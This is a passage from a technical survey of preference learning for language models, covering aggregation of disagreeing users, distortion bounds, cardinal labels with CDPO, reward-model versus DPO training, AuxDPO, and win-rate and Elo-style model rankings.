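*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose this slightly annoys the 80% of users who are well off, lowering each one's utility by 0.1, and raises the utility of each of the others by 1. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.12, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to their combined comparisons would therefore learn to leave it out.

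Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons each response wins. They also prove that if people choose without error and the data do not record who made each choice, no method can always rank responses by average reward, even with unlimited comparisons.

Even when people disagree, the Borda count usually gives the same ranking as the average reward if each person's reward for a response differs from the average by a random amount drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because people differ much more about the grant than about the alternative.

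A policy might try to help the person who is worst off instead of maximizing the average reward. However, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that comparisons determine each person's reward only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to one person's reward for every response can change who is worst off, and therefore which response is recommended, but not which response has the highest average reward. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem, and the average is the sum that gives everyone equal weight.

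The problem also remains when we know exactly how noisy each person is. In another of their examples, three equally common types of reader compare summaries, and each type follows the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers in a hurry | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers with a slight preference for medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

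The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so DPO ranks it first. A reader's strong preference for a long summary affects the ranking little more than a moderate one, because the logistic curve flattens. A preference of strength 1 raises the choice rate from 50% to 73%, and a preference of strength 4 raises it only to 98%.

### How much disagreement can cost

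Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a quantity from voting theory. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average reward to the average reward of the policy the method chooses. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(b × difference in reward), where σ is the logistic curve and a larger b means less noise.

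If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ) / (1 − e⁻ᵇ),

however many people take part. The bound is 1.08 for b = 1, 2.53 for b = 5 and 5.00 for b = 10.

For example, suppose b is 5 and about 20% of people get a reward of 1 from response A and 0 from any other response. The remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from any other response. The minority nearly always choose A, while the majority choose the other response only 62% of the time. With the right group sizes, every response, including A, wins exactly half of its comparisons. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish A from the others, even though its average reward is 0.199 and theirs is 0.080. If there are many responses, a guess will almost always pick one other than A and get about 40% of the highest possible average reward.

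Less noise makes the strength of a preference harder to learn, as it did for observed choices, where noise revealed the size of the gaps between options. Noise would also reveal the gaps here if one person could answer the same question many times. But the usual data mixes comparisons from many people, and a method that does not know who made which comparison cannot separate them.

The choice of method still matters, because some methods lose more than they have to. Gölz and colleagues find that the two-stage method and DPO have the same distortion in their idealised setting. For large b, this distortion is at least about b, which is twice the unavoidable amount. With a limit on the divergence from a reference policy, it can grow exponentially with b. This happens because one reward function cannot fit the preferences of people who disagree, so it fits the pairs that people compare most often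 and fits the rest poorly. The loss is severe if the divergence limit forces the policy to choose between responses that people rarely compared with each other.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion in every case. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time, without fitting a reward to the comparisons. The low distortion is an advantage of dropping the reward, but even this method cannot recover the strength of people's preferences, and in the example with b = 5 it would do no better than guessing.

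A developer who knows something about the users can sometimes do better by treating them differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group in a chosen collection, even when people belong to several groups. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the divergence limit allows it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. This is in effect the easy case, where it is enough to know which response is best.

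Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

### Asking how much better

If comparisons do not contain the strength of a preference, researchers can ask people for it directly. The usual objection is that people are bad at giving scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in their early experiments. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this objection in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 participants, who either gave numbers or said which of two items had the higher number. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons to see how often each group put two items in the wrong order. The table shows the five tasks with known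 answers.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

People who compare two items perform a different and apparently easier task than scoring each one and subtracting. The data-processing inequality therefore does not guarantee that scores are at least as informative as comparisons, even though anyone can turn scores into comparisons.

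A comparison still carries less information than a precise score, so Shah and colleagues also used both kinds of answers to estimate the underlying numbers. With five participants giving each kind of answer, comparisons produced about half the squared error of scores for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330). The errors were almost equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). They recommend trying both on a few items with known answers and using comparisons if their noise is low enough.

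This advice concerns estimation rather than identification. Shah and colleagues recovered numbers from comparisons by assuming a known form of noise, the assumption disputed here. Scores do not require that assumption if their errors are not systematic, because the noise then averages out with more data.

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are a compromise between comparisons and scores. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), more and more datasets contain them, but developers mostly use them in improvised ways, such as giving strong preferences more weight in the loss. The paper proposes ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories, and reports that its predictions are within one grade of the true grade about 85% of the time. Grades still don't settle every trade-off. If A is slightly better than C on two prompts and C is much better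 on a third, the choice between them depends on whether "much better" counts for more than twice as much as "slightly better".

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. An improvement worth $5 should matter as much as five improvements worth $1 each, which isn't true of points on a rating scale. The question is still a comparison, so people don't have to score a response on its own. Five labellers gave over 25,000 judgments on pairs of chatbot responses, and they said informally that each took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

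The labellers did not actually pay the amounts they stated, so they may have overstated them. Overstating every amount by the same factor would not affect the choice of model, but exaggerating some kinds of improvement more than others would. Differences in wealth are also a problem, because students who need a grant may be able to pay the least for information about it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which puts the labellers on a common scale but also removes any real difference in how much they have at stake. Their theory avoids this issue by assuming that only the developer's preferences count.

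### Training a policy on strengths

A developer can fit a reward model to these amounts and then optimise a policy against it. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this finds the best available model if the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and pair of responses. They also give a direct method, which they call cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO). If w is the amount that a labeller would pay to replace response y with y′, the loss is

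(β log(π_θ(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − w)².

As in DPO, the two logarithms give the policy's implicit rewards, but their difference should now equal w. If w is set to one half for every comparison, so that all preferences count as equally strong, the loss is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

In the three-prompt example, suppose people judge every pair on every prompt and C earns 0.9. C is worse than A by 0.1 on each of the first two prompts and better by 0.9 on the third. The model has to use the same probabilities for all three prompts, so the squared error is smallest when the implicit reward of C exceeds that of A by the average of these amounts,

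(−0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.23.

This is exactly the difference in average reward between the two strategies. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, CDPO uses C 91% of the time. If C earns 0.1, CDPO uses A 96% of the time. Without the amounts, DPO uses A 99% of the time in both cases.

The same averaging works when people disagree about a single prompt, provided that their reward differences are on a comparable scale. The average of these differences is the difference in average reward, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on people's scores recovers the average reward. Averaging ordinary comparisons does not give the difference in average reward, because the choice model applies a nonlinear function to each person's reward difference before averaging.

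This is a particular problem for direct methods that use comparisons, even if the developer knows which type of person made each one. Shirali and colleagues construct a direct loss that finds the right policy when every type judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no direct loss that also uses the other pairs is guaranteed to find the right policy. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

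Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the amounts contained information that comparisons did not. On held-out pairs, CDPO's implicit rewards predicted the amounts with 55.92% less squared error than DPO's. This test favours CDPO because it was trained on the same kind of label. The result shows that the amounts are partly predictable and that DPO's rewards are a poor substitute for them, but it does not show that the amounts measure what people really value.

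In a second test, labellers judged the responses of two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. This overall preference served as an independent standard for comparing the methods. In 401 trials, CDPO chose the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, and CDPO chose the preferred model in 92% of those. This is the most direct evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs, although choosing between two models is much simpler than training one.

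Whitfill and Slocum also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on simulated preferences. CDPO used the exact difference in reward between two responses, while DPO used only which response was better. CDPO's final reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Real labels would contain errors, so this result shows how much the strength of a preference could help under ideal conditions.

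The gains were smaller with the real payment data. CDPO favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO in 51.1%, both barely better than chance. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, with 66.7% to CDPO's 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%. These results fit the claim that CDPO concentrates on the improvements people consider important, but both models were weak.

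Adding a reward model to DPO would not have supplied the missing preference strengths. In the three-prompt example, nothing in error-free comparisons would lead a reward model to assign larger gaps to the third prompt than to the other two. If it assigns equal gaps to every prompt, A has the highest total, so the two-stage method makes the same mistake as DPO when C earns 0.9. Once the labels include the strengths, both methods can find C, and the direct method does so without a separate reward model.

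## When learning a reward first works better

Two-stage training often produces better language models than direct training on the same comparisons. This is puzzling because the reward model is fitted to those comparisons, so it contains no extra information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, then use experiments to look for the condition that fails in practice.

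### Why the two routes should agree

With β = 1 and no reference policy, DPO scores each response by its log-probability, log π(y|x), and picks the policy π̂ whose scores best fit the comparisons. If the reward model can express only the functions log π(y|x), one for each available policy π, then fitting it minimises the same loss over the same functions. The best-fitting reward is therefore log π̂(y|x).

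The second stage looks for the policy that maximises this reward plus a bonus for varied responses:

Σ π(y|x) log π̂(y|x) − Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x) = −KL(π ‖ π̂).

The divergence is smallest when π equals π̂, so the second stage returns the policy that DPO found directly.

For example, if 70 out of 100 people prefer A to B, DPO gives A a probability of 0.7. The reward model gives A a reward of log 0.7 = −0.357 and B a reward of log 0.3 = −1.204, and the second stage turns these back into 0.7 and 0.3. If the true preference rate is 73.1%, both methods make the same error.

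The proof holds for any number of comparisons, however few responses they cover. It assumes exact optimisation. With a reference policy, it also assumes that the policy class in use contains the policies that, out of all possible ones, fit the comparisons best.

A similar result holds for demonstrations. The SPIN algorithm trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own samples. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a linear link function, SPIN's average update is the same as that of plain imitation, so the samples add nothing.

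### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. Each model first learned to imitate human-written summaries. For the direct method, they then trained it with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons.

For the two-stage method, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same imitation model with an added layer that outputs a score. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they trained the policy on the best and worst as a new comparison. This stage also used DPO, with the same settings and number of steps, so the two methods differed only in their training pairs.

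With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, and helped more than a second pass over the human comparisons.

Because the policy might have learned to score well with GPT-4o in particular, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well each policy fit the human comparisons while staying close to its starting point. The two-stage method still did better.

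### Explanations that do not fit the results

DPO may do worse because it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses, which lets the policy drift away from the reference. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But earlier researchers did not fully close the gap when they added a penalty for this drift to DPO, and in the summarisation experiments both methods used the same form of regularisation.

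Another possibility is that extra samples make the computation easier, even if they contain no new information. Filling in more squares of a sudoku makes it easier to solve, although the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers had the model summarise additional posts, which nearly tripled the training data for the second stage, but the win rate barely rose.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the imitation model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of training with the reward model still improved the DPO policy.

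Finally, reward models may judge unfamiliar responses better than policies do. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model, a policy's log probabilities and DPO's implicit reward, all trained from the same starting model on the same data. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human comparisons best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. These results confirm that reward models generalise better but don't explain why. The difference appears even on the kind of data all three were trained on.

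### Judging can be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model needs less data to learn to judge. They call this difference a *generation-verification gap*. They give the example of a maze, where checking that a route reaches the goal without passing through a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn in every cell.

Producing text involves a similar difficulty. Suppose a summary has two words and earns a reward of 2 if its second word names the outcome of the story, and 0 otherwise. After a first word P, the reference policy names the outcome half the time. After a first word Q, it does so a tenth of the time. With β = 1, the soft values of starting with P and Q are

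log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43 and log(0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.49.

The best policy's ratio of P's probability to Q's is therefore 2.6 times the reference policy's, even though the reward does not depend on the first word. With 10,000 possible first words, the reward model still needs only one rule about the second word, while the policy needs the right adjustment for each first word.

DPO's implicit reward does not avoid this difficulty, because it is computed from the policy's word-by-word probabilities. Taking logarithms is enough to get a reward from a policy, but going the other way requires working out what each word leads to.

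Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the networks can represent both. Their account needs this assumption because, if the reward model and the policy can express equally many functions, counting those functions gives no reason to expect one to need less data than the other. Much research on deep learning supports the idea that networks learn simple functions more easily, although researchers disagree about why.

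On this account, the first stage finds a simple reward and the second finds the best policy for it, so the method never has to consider policies that are best only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the second stage loses nothing, the result is the same as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons using only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction except by fitting the reward first.

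Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best summary as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones were no better. This suggests that judging these summaries does not take a large model.

### Where the advantage disappears

If the account is right, learning a reward first should not help when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

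The first test used two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. Training with the reward model raised the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A model would have to know the reference summary to judge by this score, and a model that knew it could write it out. Using a reward model did not improve the results. A second pass of DPO raised the score slightly, so there had still been room to improve.

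Both results fit the account, but other explanations are possible. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post are likely to contain many repeats, which leaves the reward model fewer distinct summaries to choose from. With ROUGE-L, the reward model does not have access to the reference summary for a new post, so it may have predicted the scores poorly.

The account also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would fully determine the policy. When the researchers trained on different fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed roughly constant. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy. That may be true, but the experiment still did not confirm the prediction.

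### Fresh responses and the reward model

The two-stage method differs from direct training in two ways. The policy trains on new responses, and the reward model ranks them. Direct training could also use new responses if a developer collected them and asked people to compare them, but this would take more human time.

The experiment with the narrower dataset partly separates the two changes. GPT-4o had compared summaries from the imitation model, so DPO had training pairs from its own starting policy. One round with the reward model, starting from that same policy, only roughly matched DPO. This suggests that part of the usual gap arises because the older human comparisons cover summaries that other policies wrote. The reward model brought a gain only in the next round, when it scored summaries from the improved policy. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o's judgements of those new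 summaries would have helped as much.

Zhang and Ying's grid experiment supports the same conclusion. In it, ordinary DPO did far worse than a reward model with PPO, but nearly all of the difference disappeared once DPO received new comparisons. However, those comparisons contained new information about the simulated judges' preferences, which a reward model's labels cannot supply.

A reward model may therefore help partly because it can label new responses at almost no cost. This would help even if judging a response were no simpler than producing one.

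### When one of the models cannot fit the truth

The equivalence theorem also fails when the reward model and the policy differ in what they can express. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out which method is better in four cases. It assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so the only errors come from the limits of the models.

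The earlier four-response example shows all four cases. Responses of one, two, three and four sentences have rewards 0, 3, 0 and 0.5. A limited reward model must be a linear function of response length, and so must the log probabilities of a limited policy. The table gives the average reward when people compare every pair equally often, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.02.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model limited to a straight line |
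|---|---|---|
| Policy can take any form | Two-stage 3.00, direct 3.00 | Two-stage 0.08, direct 3.00 |
| Policy limited to a straight line | Two-stage 0.90, direct 0.08 | Two-stage 0.08, direct 0.08 |

When the reward model can express the true reward and the policy model can express the best policy, both methods find that policy. When only the reward model is limited, direct training is at least as good as two-stage training because it doesn't use a reward model. When only the policy is limited, two-stage training is at least as good. In the example, two-stage training learns that the two-sentence response has a reward of 3, so it chooses the slope with the highest expected reward. DPO instead chooses the slope that best explains the comparisons, which puts nearly all the probability on the worthless one-sentence response and gives a lower expected reward than the 0.88 from choosing a response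 at random.

The two methods perform equally well when their models are limited in the same way, but either can do better when the limits differ. Shi and colleagues give examples in which the method with the more flexible model does worse.

In the last case, it can help DPO if people keep comparing new responses from the current policy. Once the policy starts to favour one sentence, many of the pairs compare one sentence with two, and people nearly always prefer two. These comparisons push the policy back towards two, and it settles at an average reward of about 0.90. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO with new comparisons can beat both other methods when the two models have the same limits. But they also construct a case in which only the policy is limited and DPO still does worse than two-stage training, even with a sophisticated rule for choosing the new comparisons.

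Real systems could fall into any of these cases. The policy has the harder task, as the two-word example showed, so it is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. But developers often use reward models much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

Shi and colleagues tested the cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model's scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training did better when only the policy was limited, while DPO with new comparisons did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too. They labelled the new comparisons with the true reward, so DPO's advantage may have come partly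 from better feedback.

They also argue that larger studies fit this pattern, including experiments in which two-stage training beat DPO when the reward signal was good. They attribute DPO's early success against PPO to a weak reward model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment, DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

### Which pairs people compare

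A limited policy causes another problem for DPO. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the result can depend on how often people compare each pair, even with unlimited data. Let 𝓡 be the set of implicit rewards that the available policies can express. DPO finds the reward r in this set that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p_r(y, y′)), summed over pairs of responses,

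where n(y, y′) is the number of times people compare the pair, p* is the true preference probability and p_r is the probability that r implies. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set 𝓡. If the true reward is in the set, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the fit has to accept errors on some pairs, and the counts decide which.

Suppose the responses A, B and C again have rewards 2, 1 and 0, but the policy has a single parameter θ. Its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot make both A and B more likely than C. The table shows the policies that result when nearly all comparisons involve the same pair, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The net score is the average reward minus the penalty.

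| Method | A | B | C | Average reward | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mostly B against C | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Two-stage, with the true reward | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When people mostly compare B with C, DPO correctly learns that B is better. But this policy can only make B more likely by making A less likely, so A, the best response, becomes the least likely. The average reward falls below the reference policy's average of 1. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so poor coverage is not the cause.

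Two-stage training avoids this weakness if its reward model can express the true reward, because the counts then do not affect the fitted reward. If the model cannot express the true reward, two-stage training has the same weakness as DPO, because fitting projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express, and the counts determine the result.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the data, to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. If these numbers were free, they could explain all the comparisons and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

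Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇log π_ref(y) shows how the log probability of y changes as the parameters move away from the reference policy. Adding numbers that satisfy this condition to the reward would not change the result of two-stage training, as long as the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

In the example, increasing θ raises the log probability of A and lowers that of B at the same rate. At the reference policy, it does not change the log probability of C. The condition therefore requires A and B to have the same δ, and C's can be set to 0 because only differences matter. With β = 1, the implicit rewards become θ + δ for A, −θ + δ for B and 0 for C. Setting θ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5 gives 2, 1 and 0. These rewards fit every pair exactly, so how often each pair is compared no longer matters, as long as the comparisons include enough pairs. If people compared only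 B with C, many combinations of θ and δ would fit.

The repair is approximate. With β = 1, it gives A a probability of 0.506, compared with 0.664 for two-stage training with the true reward. With β = 10, which keeps the policy much closer to the reference, the two probabilities are 0.350 and 0.351.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on the UltraFeedback comparisons and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they instead trained on preferences built from MMLU-Pro questions and tested on held-out questions, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO, 47.2% with IPO and about 52% with AuxDPO.

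AuxDPO also did best in most tests of whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher, although IPO beat it in one test with a smaller Llama model. These experiments did not include two-stage training, so they do not show whether AuxDPO performs as well in practice.

### Learning a reward from limited data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, gave an early theoretical comparison of how much data each method needs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy's log probabilities depend on a weighted sum of d_P features. Both methods lose some reward because of the penalty. With n comparisons, the additional loss is of the order of

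√(d_R/n) for two-stage training and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 reward features and 10,000 policy features. Ignoring constants, the additional loss is 0.1 for two-stage training, which fits a reward first, and 0.32 for DPO when β is 0.32. DPO's additional loss grows as β gets smaller. Two-stage training therefore helps when the reward needs far fewer features than the policy. However, if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, two-stage training has a further error that more data cannot remove. DPO has a corresponding error, but a developer can shrink it by adjusting β.

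This comparison depends on the reward and the policy having different numbers of features. Shi and colleagues find that a gap can exist even when the numbers are the same and both models can express the truth. In their example, a response has two words with d features each, but only k of the first word's features affect the reward. This makes the reward *sparse*, so a method that looks for a few relevant features can learn it from little data.

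The same problem is not sparse for the policy. Its choice of the first word has to depend on what is likely to follow, as in the example with P and Q. The choice therefore depends on the reference policy as well as the reward, and it can involve all d features.

Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps between compared responses. Ignoring constants, this error is at most about

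k log d / n for the reward model and d/n for DPO.

With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these are about 0.001 and 0.1. The number of features is realistic, since Liu and colleagues list models whose internal representation of a text has 768 to 12,288 dimensions.

There are several reasons not to expect a hundredfold advantage in practice. One is that the figure for DPO is only an upper bound here. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO cannot do better than d/n, but their proof requires n to be at least of the order of d², which would be 100 million comparisons.

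Achieving the reward model's figure also requires searching over possible sets of k features, which quickly becomes impractical. A faster method has an error guarantee of √(k log d / n), or about 0.03 in the example. With 100 million comparisons, that guarantee is about 0.001, while DPO's error is about 0.0001. The faster method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not show that it beats DPO in the range where DPO's limit is proven.

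Real rewards may also be less sparse than in the example. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 10,000 features, that would put k between 420 and 750 and the reward model's error between 0.04 and 0.07, not far below DPO's 0.1. The theorem covers only two-word responses and assumes that the weights for the second word are already known.

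Their experiment with real models is more modest but does not depend on these assumptions. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better, or which was safer. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both tasks. Swamy and colleagues found no such trend in their summarisation experiments, which used up to 93,000 comparisons and measured the quality of the final policy.

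## Comparing and ranking policies without a reward function

Developers often have several finished policies and only need to know which is best, for example when deciding whether a new version of a chatbot should replace the old one. They can show people responses from both versions and count how often people prefer each. Being preferred more often is slightly different from having the higher value.

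### Win rates

The *win rate* of policy π₁ against policy π₂ is the probability that a person prefers π₁'s response, averaged over prompts, responses and judges:

w(π₁, π₂) = E[P(y₁ preferred to y₂)],

where y₁ comes from π₁ and y₂ from π₂ for the same prompt. A tie usually counts as half a win. To estimate the win rate, a developer collects one response from each policy for n prompts, asks people to choose, and computes the share ŵ that π₁ wins. This requires no reward, link function or choice model. If the comparisons are independent and there are no ties, the standard error is

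√(ŵ(1 − ŵ)/n).

If the new version wins 240 of 400 comparisons, its estimated win rate is 60%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 65%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 9,200 comparisons. The standard error formula understates the uncertainty when the same prompts or judges recur, because 400 votes on 40 prompts give less information about other prompts than 400 votes on 400 prompts. Treating all the votes on a prompt as a single observation corrects for repeated prompts.

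### Winning more often with less reward

Suppose a steady policy always earns a reward of 1, while a risky policy earns 0 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The risky policy has the higher value, 1.2, but judges who never make mistakes prefer the steady policy's result 60% of the time. If the risky policy sometimes earned 300 instead of 3, its value would be 120 and it would still lose 60% of comparisons. The win rate depends only on how often a policy does better, while the value also depends on how much better it does. The same mismatch can arise across prompts, when one policy does slightly better on most prompts and much worse on the rest.

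Noisier judges can give a better verdict here. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the risky policy wins

0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 51.4%

of comparisons. If the judges were twice as reliable, it would win only 46.4%. The exception is a linear link, under which the share of votes depends only on the average difference in reward. The policy with the higher value then always wins more than half, provided that no single difference is large enough to make the judges certain.

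Sign-SZPO asks judges to compare batches of results for this reason. Zhang and Ying call ε_D, the smallest gap in value that batches of size D can reliably reveal, the *distinguishability*. Whenever V(π₁) exceeds V(π₀) by at least ε_D, it must be true that

E[σ(r̄₁ − r̄₀)] − ½ ≥ ½ [σ((V(π₁) − V(π₀))/2) − ½],

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average rewards of the two batches and σ is the link function. The right-hand side is positive, so the better policy has to win more than half the votes by a certain margin. The steady and risky policies fail this condition when errorless judges compare single results, so ε₁ must be larger than 0.2, the gap between their values. In an example of Zhang and Ying's, a policy has to lead by more than 0.375 before it wins most errorless comparisons, and by more than 0.277 under the logistic link.

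If judges who make no errors compare the average of two results from each policy, the risky policy wins 64% of the time, because it only has to earn 3 once. If they compare averages of 100 results, it wins about 91% of the time.

A developer who wants users to prefer the new version as often as possible can use the win rate as the target. If rare disasters or rare large benefits matter, the win rate is the wrong target, however many votes the developer collects.

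### One score per model

Comparing many models by their win rates takes a lot of votes. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so spreading these votes evenly would give each pair about 196 votes and each win rate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

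The website does not spread votes evenly. It favours pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. To estimate the win rate θ(a) for a pair of models a, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair:

θ̂(a) = (1/T) Σ Hₜ 1{Aₜ = a} / Pₜ(a).

Here T is the total number of votes, Aₜ is the pair shown at vote t, and Pₜ(a) is the probability that the website shows pair a at that vote. Hₜ is 1 if the designated model of the pair wins and 0 otherwise, and 1{Aₜ = a} is 1 if the pair shown is a and 0 otherwise. If the website shows a pair once in 100 votes on average, each vote on that pair counts 100 times. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average without using a score for either model.

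The public ranking instead uses a Bradley-Terry score for each model. This reduces 1,225 unknown win rates to 49 unknown scores, since one score can be set by convention, and lets votes on one pair help predict the results for others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that a plain average of win rates would be inadequate because it ignores the strength of the opponents, and that the scores require every model to be linked to every other through a chain of comparisons. If no model in one group were ever compared with a model in another, adding 100 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well.

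Scores usually appear on the scale used for chess ratings. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) sets out, a lead of Δ points implies an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

A score can summarize a model's results without reflecting a real quantity inside the model. When every pair has equal weight, the best-fitting scores reproduce each model's average win rate against the others, even if they mispredict the win rates of individual pairs. Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid with many votes even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. The resulting confidence intervals show how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but not how well those scores predict any particular match.

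Close rankings can also be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing very few votes can change which models rank highest.

### Cycles and near-copies

Three policies can beat each other in a cycle even if every judge shares the same reward function and never makes a mistake. Suppose each policy earns one of three rewards with equal probability:

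| Policy | Possible rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

X beats Y in five of the nine possible combinations, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five. Changing X's 9 to 90 would raise its value to 32 without changing any of these results.

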